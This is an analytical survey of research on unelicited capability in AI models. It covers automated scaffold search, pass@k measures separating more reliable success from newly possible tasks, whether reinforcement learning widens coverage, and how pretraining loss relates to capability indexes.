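On text classification, with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the best scaffold averaged 48.6% on test examples, compared with 40.9% for the best one designed by people, and gave the model less than a quarter as much text. Accuracy rose from 29% to 45% at predicting criminal charges but fell from 16% to 14% at predicting the ingredients of chemical reactions. On nine datasets not used in the search, the average advantage shrank to 2.9 points.

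In *Meta-Harness*, the model that writes the scaffold is often stronger than the model that uses it, which is a problem for estimating what would happen in a stall. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes this outside help by having each model improve its own scaffold. The system groups the model's failures by cause, and the model proposes several small edits, each aimed at one kind of failure. The system keeps an edit only if it raises the score on at least one of two sets of tasks without lowering the score on the other. The model sees logs from only one of the sets.

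Edited scaffolds improved the results of all three models tested on all three benchmarks. The edits addressed each model's weaknesses. MiniMax M2.5 tended to explore for too long without producing anything, so its new scaffold included instructions to create the required file early and to change course after 50 tool messages. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B kept repeating commands that had failed, so its new scaffold included an instruction not to. No stronger model was involved, so developers could keep making improvements like these during a stall.

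In *AutoSaddler*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) paid more attention to whether improvements carry over to new tasks. Their system, which also runs on Opus 4.6, diagnoses failures on a small batch of tasks, edits the scaffold and retries the same batch. If the score improves, it tests the new version on a separate development set, and it records what worked for later rounds. For two of the three benchmarks, the final test tasks came from different groups than the practice tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, for example, the system practised on one software project and the researchers tested the result on three others.

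The table shows selected results from the three systems. The *Self-Harness* results are scores on tasks whose logs the model never saw, and they include the largest and smallest gains in points.

| Study | Model and benchmark | Before | After | Test tasks kept out of the search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B, text classification | 40.9% | 48.6% | Yes |
| Lee and colleagues | Opus 4.6, Terminal-Bench 2 | 74.7% | 76.4% | No |
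| Zhang and colleagues (*Self-Harness*) | GLM-5, AppWorld | 41.1% | 77.8% | Only their logs |
| Zhang and colleagues (*Self-Harness*) | GLM-5, SWE-bench Verified | 48.5% | 50.0% | Only their logs |
| Park and colleagues | Opus 4.6, GAIA2 | 53.0% | 62.0% | Yes |
| Park and colleagues | Opus 4.6, SWE-Bench Pro | 37.3% | 46.9% | Yes |
| Park and colleagues | Opus 4.6, Terminal-Bench 2 | 40.0% | 50.0% | Yes |

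The *AutoSaddler* results are the most convincing because the tests were the strictest. (One sentence in the paper gives the SWE-Bench Pro gain as 8.4 points, but the scores differ by 9.6.) On GAIA2, a simulated smartphone on which the agent runs errands, the system generated 39 edits at an average of $14.56 each, or about $570 in total. It reached its best development score after about 1,000 trial runs, which would have used about 550 million input tokens at the average rate. So Opus 4.6 had at least about 9 points of unelicited capability on GAIA2, which could be elicited for a tiny fraction of the cost of pretraining. A second search gained about 7 points on the largest group of test tasks, where the first had gained about 9, so the result wasn't due to chance.

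Small models can gain a great deal from a better scaffold. On AppWorld, where an agent carries out errands across several applications, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B rose from 22.5% to 52.2% across all tasks. That put it ahead of the starting scores of MiniMax M2.5 (48.6%) and GLM-5 (44.4%). But when those models got improved scaffolds too, they moved ahead again, with GLM-5 reaching 85%. On Terminal-Bench 2, a good scaffold didn't come close to making up for a weaker model. The best scaffold for Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 scored 37.6%, while the worst of the ten that Lee and colleagues list for Opus 4.6 scored 58%.

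Stronger models' scores also depend on the scaffold. The 58% was Opus 4.6's score in Claude Code. With a scaffold that Lee and colleagues found by automated search, the same model scored 76.4% on the same tasks. An evaluator who had seen only the Claude Code result would have missed about 18 points, though some of that gap may come from tuning the scaffold to those particular tasks.

### Weak starting points

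It is easy to improve a bad scaffold. Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, measured how much this matters. They gave five AI models the job of improving scaffolds for other, mostly cheaper models on four benchmarks, and kept the final test tasks hidden. They report the share of the possible improvement that each model achieved,

g = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

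so going from 40% to 70% gives g = 0.5. This is meant to allow for the fact that a good scaffold leaves less room for improvement.

Even so, g fell sharply as the starting scaffold got better. On GAIA it averaged 0.31 when the search started from a stub that couldn't answer any question, 0.16 from a scaffold that scored 47.5%, and 0.02 from one that scored 59.6%. In the last case, 45 searches raised the score by an average of about one point. The results on Terminal-Bench were similar.

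Some of the large gains also shrink or disappear when compared with software that anyone can download. On OfficeQA, a test of answering questions from documents, the best combination of model and coding tool raised the average score from 34% to about 78%, but an existing open-source scaffold scored 73% with the same target model and no tuning. On Terminal-Bench and GAIA, the best combination scored below the best existing scaffold. *Self-Harness* also began from a deliberately minimal scaffold, so its largest gains probably overstate what the same method would add to a polished product.

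This is the best evidence so far that better scaffolds can draw out only a little unused capability, at least for well-developed agents on familiar tasks. It isn't conclusive, because a search can miss improvements that exist. One of the Terminal-Bench scaffolds was a slow build of OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. It ran out of time on 45 of 111 attempts and scored 38%, while the normal version timed out on 9 attempts and scored 61%. Searches that started from the slow build gained only about one point on average, even though the normal version was 23 points better. The rules of the test may have prevented some of the necessary changes.

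The searches were also short, each limited to the equivalent of four passes through the practice tasks and four through the validation tasks. But the models doing the editing had no limit on their own computation, and runs in which they used more of it did no better than other runs of the same kind. More thinking by the same model therefore doesn't seem to help much. Over eight months of releases, however, newer Claude and GPT models consistently found larger improvements than the earliest ones. In a stall, developers wouldn't have newer models to find better scaffolds.

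### Tuning to one benchmark

Lee and colleagues searched for a scaffold and scored it on the same 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. They explain that the benchmark is too small and expensive to divide, and that other teams also tune their scaffolds on it. They also checked the scaffold's code for hints about particular tasks. But a scaffold can fit a set of tasks too closely without containing such hints, and the one they found beat the better of its two starting scaffolds by only 1.7 points, or about one and a half tasks.

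When Park and colleagues ran the *Meta-Harness* method themselves and tested the results on unseen tasks, most of the benefit disappeared. It scored 43.3% on Terminal-Bench 2, compared with 40.0% for the original scaffold, gained 0.2 points on GAIA2, and lost 2 points on SWE-Bench Pro. The test may be somewhat unfair, because a competing team ran it and had to adapt the method to larger programs. But their own system also lost its gains on GAIA2 when they removed the development set and the step that draws lessons from each round. Its score fell to 50.6%, below the 53.0% of the scaffold it had started from.

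They also found that changes to the wording of instructions fixed 58% of the failing tasks in a batch but broke 17% of the passing ones. Changes to the code, such as new tools, fixed 55% and broke only 8%. An instruction written for one situation tends to affect the model in many others, whereas a tool has an effect only when the model uses it.

Choosing among versions also creates a bias. If an engineer tries 20 equally good scaffolds, one will look best by luck. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, the final test score was lower than the best validation score in 115 of the 162 runs that had a validation score. *Self-Harness* has a subtler version of this problem. The model never read logs from the "held-out" tasks, but their scores helped decide which edits to keep, and any edit that lowered them was rejected. This makes it less impressive that all nine combinations improved on those tasks, although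 gains of 20 or 30 points are too large to be luck.

### Extra computation

Some scaffolds improve scores mainly by doing more work on each task. In one *HarnessOpt-Bench* search on OfficeQA, Claude Opus 5 first had the target model research each question three times and merge the answers, then raised the number to four, five, and finally six. Across searches with the same coding tool, Opus 5's scaffolds averaged a final score of about 78% and used 1.8 million tokens per question, while GPT-5.6 Sol's averaged about 66% and used 0.5 million. The scores alone don't show how much of Opus 5's lead came from better software and how much came from using more than three times as many tokens.

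This still counts as elicitation, but unless the cost is reported, nobody can compare the result with what another scaffold achieves for the same money. Gundlach and colleagues likewise found that some specialist scaffolds were more accurate only because they used many more tokens. Accuracy can also rise with less input, as it did for the *Meta-Harness* classifier.

### Moving to another model

Scaffolds that a search has tuned to one model often help other models less. Ursekar and colleagues ran every final scaffold, unchanged, on two models not used in the search. On three of the four benchmarks, the scaffolds kept only part of their benefit. The OfficeQA scaffolds that Opus 5 produced in the searches just described had g = 0.67 on the original target, a DeepSeek model, but g fell to 0.46 on xAI's Grok Build 0.1 and to 0.17 on GPT-5.4 mini. Some scaffolds failed completely for trivial reasons,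 such as sending a setting that the new model's interface didn't accept. GAIA was an exception, but only because the original stub scored zero with every model, so any scaffold that worked counted as a gain.

In other studies, scaffolds developed with one model also helped others. The GAIA2 scaffold that Park and colleagues developed with Opus 4.6 raised that model's score by 9 points and Haiku 4.5's by 5.6. For olympiad-level maths, Lee and colleagues searched for a good way to look up similar solved problems and show them to the model. The model used in the search gained 3 points on new problems, and the average gain across that model and four others was 4.7. Relevant examples can help almost any model, while an instruction to stop repeating failed commands helps only a model that repeats them. In Salsabil and colleagues' comparison, the techniques that a newer model rarely beat were likewise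 those that supplied facts about the project.

These ratios are the closest yet to a measurement of the carry-over share. The OfficeQA scaffolds kept about 25% of their benefit on one new model and 69% on the other, and the GAIA2 scaffold kept 62%. With a new model every 3.5 months, the $10,000-a-month test runner would be worth about $38,000 at a carry-over share of 25% and about $71,000 at 69%. However, all these tests moved a scaffold to a rival's model or a weaker one. A company that upgrades to the next version of the same model might keep more of the benefit, because the two versions probably behave similarly. It might keep less if the new version no longer makes the mistakes that the scaffold was built to prevent.

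## Telling more reliable success from newly possible tasks

A scaffold can raise an agent's average score by making it more reliable at tasks it already completes sometimes, or by letting it complete tasks it never could before. Suppose a coding agent never fixes 60 of 100 test bugs and fixes each of the other 40 on half its attempts, so its average score is 20%. One new scaffold raises its success rate on those 40 bugs to 75%. Another leaves that rate at 50% but lets the agent fix 20 more bugs half the time. Both raise the average to 30%. Someone who ran the old agent several times and tested each repair could already have fixed the original 40 bugs, but no number of runs would have fixed the additional 20.

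### Counting successes over many attempts

Researchers tell these cases apart with pass@k, the share of tasks that a system solves at least once in k attempts. If it has a chance p of solving a task each time, and the attempts are independent, then for that task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@1 is the average score. An agent with a 5% chance of success per attempt fails 64 times in a row with probability 0.95^64, or about 4%, so its pass@64 is about 96%. In the example, pass@64 is about 40% for both the old agent and the more reliable one, and about 60% for the agent that can fix more bugs.

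Nobody knows p, so researchers run n attempts, count the c successes, and work out what share of all possible groups of k attempts would include a success:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those choices that contain only failures. With 2 successes in 10 attempts, 56 of the 120 groups of three contain only failures, so the pass@3 estimate is 53%. Using p = 2/10 in the earlier formula would give 49%, and estimates made that way are too low on average.

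A run of failures doesn't prove that a task is impossible. An agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success on each attempt would fail 128 times in a row 88% of the time. A task can therefore only be called newly solved relative to some number of attempts.

### What better scaffolds changed

Kim, Seo and colleagues applied this measure to scaffolds in *Elicitation or Expansion?* (October 2026). They call more frequent success on already solvable tasks "elicitation" and success on a wider range of tasks "expansion", although both count as elicitation in the usual, broader sense. Claude Opus 5 wrote up to 40 scaffolds in each run of Meta-Harness, the automated scaffold search. They then ran the original scaffold and the selected new one 64 or 128 times on each test task.

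They also tested a stronger reference in the original scaffold, either a larger model or the same model with more reasoning. This shows whether a better scaffold can substitute for a better model. For three prediction tests, they improved the scaffold of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and used GPT-OSS-120B as the reference. The models had to predict the criminal charges in a case for LawBench, a diagnosis for Symptom2Disease, and the ingredients of a chemical reaction for USPTO.

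| Test | Attempts | 20B, original scaffold | 20B, new scaffold | 120B, original scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LawBench | 1 | 18.9% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| LawBench | 64 | 53% | 56% | 60% |
| Symptom2Disease | 1 | 82.1% | 84.7% | 85.1% |
| Symptom2Disease | 64 | 95.8% | 94.8% | 95.8% |
| USPTO | 1 | 6.3% | 9.6% | 16.9% |
| USPTO | 64 | 28% | 32% | 35% |

On LawBench, the small model with the new scaffold beat the large model by 16.05 points with one attempt. The large model overtook it at 11 attempts and led 60% to 56% at 64. Compared with the original scaffold, the new one raised the small model's score by 25 points with one attempt but only 3 with 64.

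The original scaffold had solved 53 of the 100 LawBench cases at least once. The new one solved 49 of those and 7 others. The 49 retained cases account for 21 of the 25 points gained in the single-attempt score, so most of the improvement was in reliability. The 7 new cases contributed 4.64 points, so the new scaffold solved them on about two thirds of its attempts, far too often to be luck. USPTO also had 7 newly solved cases, but they added only 0.19 points, or fewer than two successes each in 64 attempts, which could easily be luck.

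Even the LawBench gain at 64 attempts is fragile. The new scaffold normally rebuilds its store of worked examples for each round of attempts, which adds variety. When Kim and colleagues built the store once and reused it, pass@64 fell back to 53%, while pass@1 stayed close to 44%.

Tasks in which the agent can look things up gave better evidence of new abilities. HotpotQA questions require facts from two pages. One asked about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffold's second search restated the question, so it never reached the page on George Litto, the producer, in 128 runs. The new scaffold searched for what the first search had found. It reached the page in 125 runs and answered correctly in 122. Repeating the original scaffold would have suggested that the model, Qwen3-8B, couldn't answer this question, though it could with a better search.

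Across all HotpotQA questions, the improved scaffolds made Qwen3-8B about as good as Qwen3-32B, a model four times its size. GPT-OSS-20B with a new scaffold beat GPT-OSS-120B after 128 attempts, by 89% to 85%. On AppWorld, the improved scaffolds also came close overall to the reference, which was GPT-OSS-120B with high instead of medium reasoning effort.

Results on the hard tasks were less encouraging. On hard HotpotQA questions, Qwen3-8B solved 70.7% within 128 attempts with its original scaffold and between 70.7% and 73.2% with the new ones, compared with 78.0% for Qwen3-32B. These percentages imply 41 hard questions, so the new scaffolds added at most one. With each of the 40 scaffolds from one search, Qwen3-8B scored below Qwen3-32B on these questions at every number of attempts. Another search focused on hard questions raised pass@1 from 56.9% to 59.3%, almost equal to the larger model's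 59.5%, but pass@128 stayed at 73.2%. On hard AppWorld tasks, new scaffolds raised coverage from 82.5% to between 88.9% and 92.1%, though the best of them only matched the high-effort reference.

The larger model's advantage here means that the scaffolds were not a full substitute for a better model on hard tasks. They may still have elicited some capability, and longer searches might have narrowed the gap.

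Average scores can also rise because a model's answers better fit the format that the scoring rule expects. Qwen3-32B often answered HotpotQA questions in full sentences, such as "The player is a right-back for Liverpool." The usual scoring rule accepted only "right-back", which made Qwen3-32B look worse than a smaller model until Kim and colleagues changed the rule. A scaffold that fixed the format would have raised the score without helping the model answer any more questions.

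### Whether reinforcement learning widens coverage

Researchers were already having the same argument about reinforcement learning. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after training on problems with automatically checkable answers. The trained models did better when allowed a few attempts at each problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, an original 32-billion-parameter model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The pattern was the same in programming and visual reasoning.

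Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the untrained model's solutions to 25 maths problems that it had rarely solved, and found at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of the problems. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar check on 29 problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterward. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

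The training method makes this plausible. For each problem, the model typically produces several solutions, and training makes it more likely to produce those that score above the group's average. If every solution fails, all score zero and none is above average. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the model then learns nothing from the problems it most needs to learn.

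Training can also make a model forget rare solutions. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that most updates go to problems the model can already solve. A problem solved once in eight attempts has an estimated pass@256 of nearly 100%, so more training on it can't widen coverage but can make the model's answers less varied. On two harder maths benchmarks, extending training from 5 to 20 passes through the data raised average pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% but cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

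But a fall in the total can hide gains on individual problems. Chen and colleagues found that after training, a model solved some problems that it had previously failed 256 times, but could no longer solve a larger number of others. Some of these gains may be luck, since a second set of 256 attempts would solve a few problems that the first set missed. A better test was to train only on problems that a model had failed in all eight attempts, penalising wrong answers. This raised pass@256 above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. A refined version of the method raised it from 53.3% to 63.3% on AIME 2025, a maths competition with 30 problems, but barely changed it on three larger benchmarks.

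Tools may give reinforcement learning more room to widen coverage. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, measured pass@(k,T), the chance of success in k attempts with at most T rounds of tool use in each. Extra attempts can't replace a missing round when the second search depends on the result of the first. On 100 HotpotQA questions of this sort, with 64 attempts at each, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 77 before training and 81 after. It gained five questions and lost one. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time, so this is weak evidence. Coverage on maths didn't change, but the training had included no maths.

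Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, made a stronger case with an artificial puzzle whose rules let them check every step. They pretrained a small model on single steps, then trained it further by rewarding only correct final answers. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts, while the trained model solved problems within 16. It had learned to combine several steps into one. They repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits, using 40 problems at each of four increasing levels of difficulty. The starting model rarely solved these problems even in 1,024 attempts, but the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of them within 16. It also used a shortcut that training had never required, and did so correctly on 7 of 9 circuits.

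The harder problems were hard because a solution written one step at a time would exceed the length limit. With a higher limit, the starting models might have solved many of them using steps they could already perform. Still, finding a valid shortcut is more than repeating a complete solution the model could already produce, and people often make progress in mathematics by finding shortcuts.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) found both patterns in the same models. After maths training, pass@1024 usually fell on maths. On BoxNet, a task that Qwen3-14B rarely solved at first, pass@1024 rose from 34% to 51%. Adding programming problems to the training mix reversed the direction of the change on one programming benchmark.

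They also show mathematically that training can widen coverage without creating a new strategy, by making a rare one more common. If training raises the chance of success on each attempt from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts (pass@1024) rises from about 10% to nearly 100%. The task would look newly possible even though the model could already do it on rare occasions. The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as a new ability, since the change is practically equivalent to one for someone who can make 1,000 attempts.

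Another October study, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), found that small changes to an untrained model's output can recover most of the average gain from training. It compared Qwen3-4B with a trained version on 120 competition problems. The trained version scored more than 9 points higher with one attempt per problem, but with 256 attempts both solved about 61%. Making the untrained model begin each answer with "Alright", as the trained one did, recovered 35% of the average gain. Using the trained model's choice of word or word fragment at about 4% of positions recovered 90% and raised pass@256 to 67.5%. That is clearly better than the trained model's result, though the improvement over the untrained model could be chance. Training had therefore taught the model useful choices but made its answers less varied, so comparing coverage before and after training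 understated the benefit.

Help from another model widens coverage more consistently. Yue and colleagues found that training a model on a stronger model's worked solutions raised its success rate at every number of attempts. In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues gave each model a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near the limit of its ability, then applied reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. In the 2026 paper *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, ordinary training raised pass@256 by 2 to 4 points on two very small models, and the best teacher-guided method added another 10. In a stall, this kind of help would benefit only models weaker than the best one.

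### Using repeated sampling to estimate unelicited capability

Repeated sampling gives a rough idea of how much a model's results could improve with better selection among its answers. Yue and colleagues trained one model with six reinforcement learning methods. In every case, the original model's pass@256 was more than 40 points higher than the trained model's pass@1. Much of what the original model could do occasionally was therefore still unreliable after training. On all three prediction tests in the scaffold study, the original scaffold's pass@64 was also higher than the new scaffold's pass@1.

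However, someone has to recognise those occasional successes to use them. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini five attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1. When the models chose among their own answers, the average score rose from 68.2% to 72.3%. Using the benchmark's tests to choose raised it from 67.6% to 82.0%. The models' own choices therefore produced less than a third of the available gain. A programmer with good tests could get much of the rest, but someone choosing among five business strategies probably couldn't.

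Checking answers also fails if they are easy to guess. On FiNER, a financial labelling task, random guessing would find the right label within eight attempts about half the time. A high pass@k is then weak evidence of ability, which is why it matters to check the reasoning by hand in maths.

Repeated sampling can also underestimate unelicited capability. The agent that never reached the page on George Litto needed a different search, and more attempts with the same scaffold would probably have kept failing. Wang and colleagues found that automated scaffold search did worse than five plain attempts on Terminal-Bench. But on ARC-AGI-3, where an agent must learn unfamiliar games by playing them, it did 80% better than repeated refinement with a fixed scaffold.

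Most of this evidence comes from small models. The reinforcement learning experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and many had fewer than 10 billion. Wang and colleagues tested frontier models, but with only five attempts. A model with a 1% chance of succeeding at a task on each attempt would fail all five 95% of the time. Larger models may have more abilities that they show only rarely and that training could strengthen, or they may have fewer, if their developers have already made most of them reliable.

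## Measuring what further training gets out of the same base model

Leading developers apply reinforcement learning to much larger models, and with far more compute, than most published experiments do. Figures that OpenAI and Anthropic released in late 2026 give a rough idea of how much they gain from it. The gain may be larger than scaffolds can provide, because a scaffold only gives the model better instructions, tools and information. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the weights, and therefore how the model responds to any input, without needing a new base model.

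Reasoning models are the clearest past case of a large reserve of unelicited capability that few people knew about. By 2022 researchers knew that asking a model to reason step by step improved its answers to maths problems. Hardly anyone outside the laboratories knew how much more the answers would improve if developers trained a model to reason at length, because the public couldn't use such a model until OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. OpenAI had probably known for some time. AI Futures Project's best guess, in *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, is that the company began training its base models to reason around 2023 or 2024, using high-quality examples and problems that a computer could grade. An outsider who had tried every known prompt and scaffold on GPT-4o in the summer of 2024 would still have missed most of the improvement this training would bring.

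The gains from reasoning didn't all come at once. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, said that reasoning had an "overhang of compute, data, and algorithmic efficiency improvements". His example was the step from o1-preview to o3, which could use tools while it reasoned. The idea was obvious, but it took months to implement.

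### Judging the base model on its own

Working out how much further training adds requires a measure of the base model that ignores such training. Pretraining loss is one. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next token (a word or piece of a word). The tester does this for every token in a text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results:

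L = −(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is e^L, so people also call the loss "log-perplexity".

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) reports OpenAI's losses back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards most other methods in AI as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from learning to predict data. According to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. So GPT-4 gave the right token a typical probability of 40%, up from 37% for GPT-3.5. A later model, with a loss of about 0.76 and a typical probability of 47%, began to produce major results in mathematics.

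The test text is OpenAI's own code, which it keeps out of the training data. In remarks collected as *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI staff explain that if the test text is too similar to the training data, a model that merely memorises more will seem more intelligent.

Loss is useful for measuring elicitation for two reasons. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, and according to overfeed.news' account of Pachocki's post, reasoning before answering doesn't lower it. If two models have the same loss and one is much more capable, the difference probably arose after pretraining.

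Losses from different companies aren't comparable, because each company uses its own code and divides text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose one model divides a program into 1,000 tokens and has a loss of 0.90 per token, for a total of 900. A second model that predicts the whole program equally well, but divides it into 1,200 tokens, has a loss of 0.75 per token. OpenAI also changed its tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a concern that the published losses may not correct for this. Comparisons among GPT-4o and later models are safer.

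### Equal loss, unequal capability

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki in December 2026 by publishing Anthropic's losses and discussing them alongside a capability index. The best-known such index, Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many benchmarks into one scale. It uses all the scores to jointly estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Anthropic's internal index is apparently built in a similar way.

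The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports, from Kaplan's figures, that GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss near 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's index and o1 scores 142.5. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives a longer list of scores. An AI model writes oaoage's articles, which is a reason for caution, but the scores listed for GPT-4o and o3 match those in Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). "Claude 3.6 Sonnet" is a common name for the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

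| Model | Released | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | nearly equal to 3.6 and 3.7 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | nearly equal to 3.5 and 3.7 | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | nearly equal to 3.5 and 3.6 | 140 |

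The index rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss hardly changed. The three Claude models gained 10 points, 7 of them with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model. Equal loss suggests that the later models' greater capability did not come from better prediction. It doesn't prove that two products share a base model, since a developer could have pretrained a new network that predicted code equally well.

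GPT-4.5 had a clearly better base model than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher, while reasoning training on a base about as good as GPT-4o's added 22 points. GPT-4.5 is therefore a likely case of unelicited capability. In a piece on why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, Epoch AI argues that giving a model of GPT-4.5's size the same post-training would have taken too much time or too much compute for experiments. OpenAI released GPT-5 instead. With the same 22-point gain, GPT-4.5 would have scored 159, but no published result shows whether reasoning training would have added that much.

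### Converting points into months

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* cites Epoch AI's estimate that the best score on its index rises by 16.6 points a year. At that rate, the 15.5 points between GPT-4o and o1 equal about 11 months of normal progress. The 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 equal about 16 months, although o3 was released only 11 months after GPT-4o.

This conversion mixes two indexes, so it is accurate only if their points are the same size. If one point on Anthropic's index equaled 0.8 points on Epoch AI's, o1's lead over GPT-4o would shrink to 9 months, and if it equaled 1.25, the lead would grow to 14 months. The conversion also assumes that a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale, which depends on how the statisticians built the index.

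Another difficulty is that normal progress already includes reasoning training. In a data insight on the pace of AI progress, Epoch AI found that growth in its index sped up by 90% in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning arrived. At the earlier, slower rate, o1's lead would equal about 21 months of progress. The slower rate is better for estimating how much base-model progress the training replaced, and the faster rate is better for estimating how far behind a company would fall without it.

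### Later gains at a fixed loss

GPT-4o and o3 come from the period when reasoning training was new, so they may show an unusually large gain. Ivanov tested whether models kept improving after that, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured each base model's loss on recent text, which is lower when the model predicts the text better, and corrected for differences in tokenization. He then fitted a linear formula predicting Epoch score from loss and release date, which explained 90% of the variation in scores. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0).

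The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so gains outside pretraining account for about half of the total. A year of these gains equals about six months of normal progress. They came at less than a third of the rate OpenAI achieved between GPT-4o and o3, which fits the idea that the first discovery was exceptional.

Release date is a proxy for everything that improved over time, including some things that would be lost in a stall. For example, developers of open models can train on answers from stronger closed models. But a developer with no hope of a better base model would presumably put more effort into post-training than these developers did. Ivanov doubts that the result necessarily applies to the leading closed models.

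One published attempt at heavy further training achieved fairly little. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, OpenAI fine-tuned it as an attacker would, to be as dangerous as possible in biology, chemistry and hacking. OpenAI used its own training system, one of the best in the field, but its safety advisers concluded that the model still fell short of the "High" level of risk in all three areas. On most of the tests, at least one existing open model came close to the fine-tuned version without any special training. The result is only a lower bound on what further training could do. But gpt-oss-120b, like most leading models now, was already a reasoning model, so it had already received the kind of training that produced the jump from GPT-4o to o1.

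### Training compared with longer reasoning

A reasoning model is better partly because training improved it and partly because it produces far more text before it answers. The developer pays for the training once, but the extra text adds to the cost of every question.

In October 2025, Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who also studies AI scaling, used the developers' published charts to try to separate how much training helps directly from how much it helps by allowing longer reasoning. He found that in the first step from a base model to a reasoning model, training noticeably improved results even when answers stayed the same length. It also let the model make good use of reasoning about 30 times longer, which improved results much more.

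In OpenAI's charts for o1, a hundredfold increase in the compute used for reinforcement learning raised the model's score on AIME, a maths competition, from about 33% to 66%. A hundredfold increase in the compute used per answer raised it from about 20% to 80%. Both lines are roughly straight when compute is on a logarithmic scale, so a tenfold increase adds about 16 points for training and about 30 for reasoning. Ten times more training compute therefore adds about as much as three times more reasoning compute. Ord found the same ratio between o1 and o3, and between o3 and GPT-5, on several benchmarks.

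Training was still a bargain at first, because developers started with so little of it. Ord suggests that the first round may have cost about 1% as much as pretraining. These are the total costs if each later round uses ten times more reinforcement learning, with pretraining counted as 1:

| Reinforcement learning | Total training cost | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
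| 0.1 | 1.1 | 9% |
| 1 | 2 | 82% |
| 10 | 11 | 450% |

Each row represents roughly the same improvement. xAI had apparently reached the third row with Grok 4 in July 2025, and Ord thought the other leading developers were not far behind. He expected perhaps one more cheap improvement.

The cost of longer reasoning adds up faster in a popular product. Suppose, using invented prices, that the first round of reasoning training costs $1 million and that longer reasoning raises the cost of an answer from 1 cent to 30 cents. After about 3.4 million answers, users would have spent more on longer reasoning than the developer spent on that round of training.

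However, the split between the gain from training and the gain from longer reasoning depends on which is counted first. Suppose that before further training, a model scores 20% with short reasoning and, because it rambles, only 22% with long reasoning. Training then raises these scores to 30% and 60%. If the training is counted first, it adds 10 points and the longer reasoning adds 30, but if the longer reasoning is counted first, it adds only 2 and the training adds 38. Ord's finding that most of the gain comes from longer reasoning is a good guide to who pays for the gain, but it doesn't mean that users could have got it without the training.

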